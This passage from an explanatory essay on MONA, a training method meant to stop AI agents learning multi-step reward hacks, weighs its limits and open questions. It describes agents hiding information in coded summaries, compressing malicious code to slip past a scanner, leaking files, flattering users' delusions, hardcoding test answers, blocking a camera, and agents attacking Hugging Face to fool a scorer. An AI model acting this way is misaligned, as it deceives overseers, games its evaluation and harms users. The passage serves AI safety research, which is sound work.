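MONA addresses only deception that benefits the agent in a later step, though the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents it as a way to address deception in agents. The loan agents' coded summaries were deception of this kind, because the code was useless until the agent made its decision. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA could keep monitors useful for the same reason. An ordinary agent that sends malicious code might learn to compress it first to get past a scanner, but MONA would give an agent no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code would not make the step look better to the overseer.

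None of these experiments asked an observer to infer an agent's plan. Evaluators could train two agents with the same rewards, one with each method, and ask observers after every step what each agent was trying to do. The MONA agent might be easier to understand because it would take fewer strange steps, or it might be just as opaque, particularly if both agents worked in the same terse style.

Overseers could instead base their approval partly on whether they understand a step. A comment on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper, suggests telling human raters to prefer several steps they can follow over one correct leap they can't. Models would debate the merits of each step to help the raters judge long runs. This would reward legible reasoning directly, though it carries the usual risk of clear but false explanations.

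Another training method makes the learned strategy readable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to increase its reward. In one of their three environments, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusional ideas, but only if the users trusted AI. The rewritten instructions explained this strategy clearly, whereas a model that learned it through reinforcement learning rarely mentioned it in its chain of thought.

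Among models that hacked often, a monitor that read the rewritten instructions recognised the hacks more consistently than one that read the chains of thought of models trained by reinforcement learning. Deleting the offending instructions also reduced the hacking. The comparison somewhat favours instructions, because Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and usually told the second model to look for hacks. They report that the advantage remained when they left out that prompt. If the billing agent had learned to leak files in this way, a reviewer might find the strategy in its instructions before the agent took any steps.

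### Lost performance

MONA agents can't learn good plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, and in 2025 they recommended against using MONA on the systems of the time, preferring better monitoring. That advice may be outdated. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to try to fool a scorer, the sort of long, unwanted strategy that MONA is meant to discourage. But the attack happened during testing, so it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible.

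This training may limit an agent's performance less than it first appears, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, MONA performs at least as well as the expert, whereas an agent that perfectly imitated the expert could only match them. Lindner told Filan that judging research proposals is much easier than coming up with them, and expects that a MONA agent could become a better researcher than its overseer.

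Filan pointed out that even AlphaGo's Move 37 did not look foolish to everyone. Its opponent, Lee Sedol, thought about the move for a long time, and commentators began to see its merits. Some of the openings that Go programs later discovered made sense to people only after they looked about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that player. This would be a good test of how much playing strength a program loses when only approved moves are rewarded, because the rules of Go make it clear which program is better.

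### Overseers who predict too well

An overseer may want help from a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, which lets the agent learn more plans but can bring the hack back. Suppose the billing overseer uses a forecasting model to predict the score each first step will lead to. The model correctly predicts 0.7 if the agent leaves the order alone and 1.0 if it moves the closed account, but doesn't explain why. If the overseer adds these forecasts to its approval, MONA compares 1.2 with 1.4, as ordinary training does.

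Filan described the dangerous case as one where the overseer foresees the high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the preparation for it, and one who foresees both the score and the method can reject the plan. Lindner agreed but considered these two safer cases more likely, at least when people imagine the consequences themselves.

The problem of delegation is harder to dismiss. An agent might propose hiring a company or running a program to achieve a goal, and the overseer might correctly expect this to work without being able to predict how. Lindner acknowledged that approving such a step would make the reward depend on the outcome again, and had no general solution. Overseers could refuse to approve delegation, but Filan objected that it is often hard to notice, since even asking a friend for help is delegation.

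### Harm within a single step

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. A chatbot that flatters its users can earn approval immediately, and in the coding experiment some agents wrote programs that simply listed the expected answer to each test. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect and fix, because one step gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation or reach situations that people don't understand.

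This means the size of a step matters a lot. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. For example, an overseer might stop an agent after an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. For agents that use computers, a reply in the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues suggests steps of perhaps 100 small actions, with the overseer also seeing each step's immediate effect.

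If the billing agent's step included both creating the link and sending it, the overseer would judge the step too late to protect the records. If steps are very short, however, each command looks routine by itself. The overseer would also need to read the earlier steps, and would then face the same difficulty as any other observer of a partial trajectory.

### Plans the model already has

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA can't rule out a model taking a step that looks good to the overseer but commits it to a harmful course later. This could happen if the model learned to plan from its original training data, or if it reasons about its goals while it works. They also could not prove a general safety guarantee, because an agent can take the first part of a hack by chance if that part earns approval. They think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

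The best evidence for MONA comes from a version of the camera environment where the agent initially always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop and to push in a single box instead, which shows that MONA can remove a hack an agent has already learned as well as keep it from discovering one. But the approval came from the calculated value of the intended behaviour, so it reliably favoured the right moves over blocking the camera. An agent with a hidden goal could choose steps that its overseer likes as much as the honest ones, and MONA would then give it no incentive to change.
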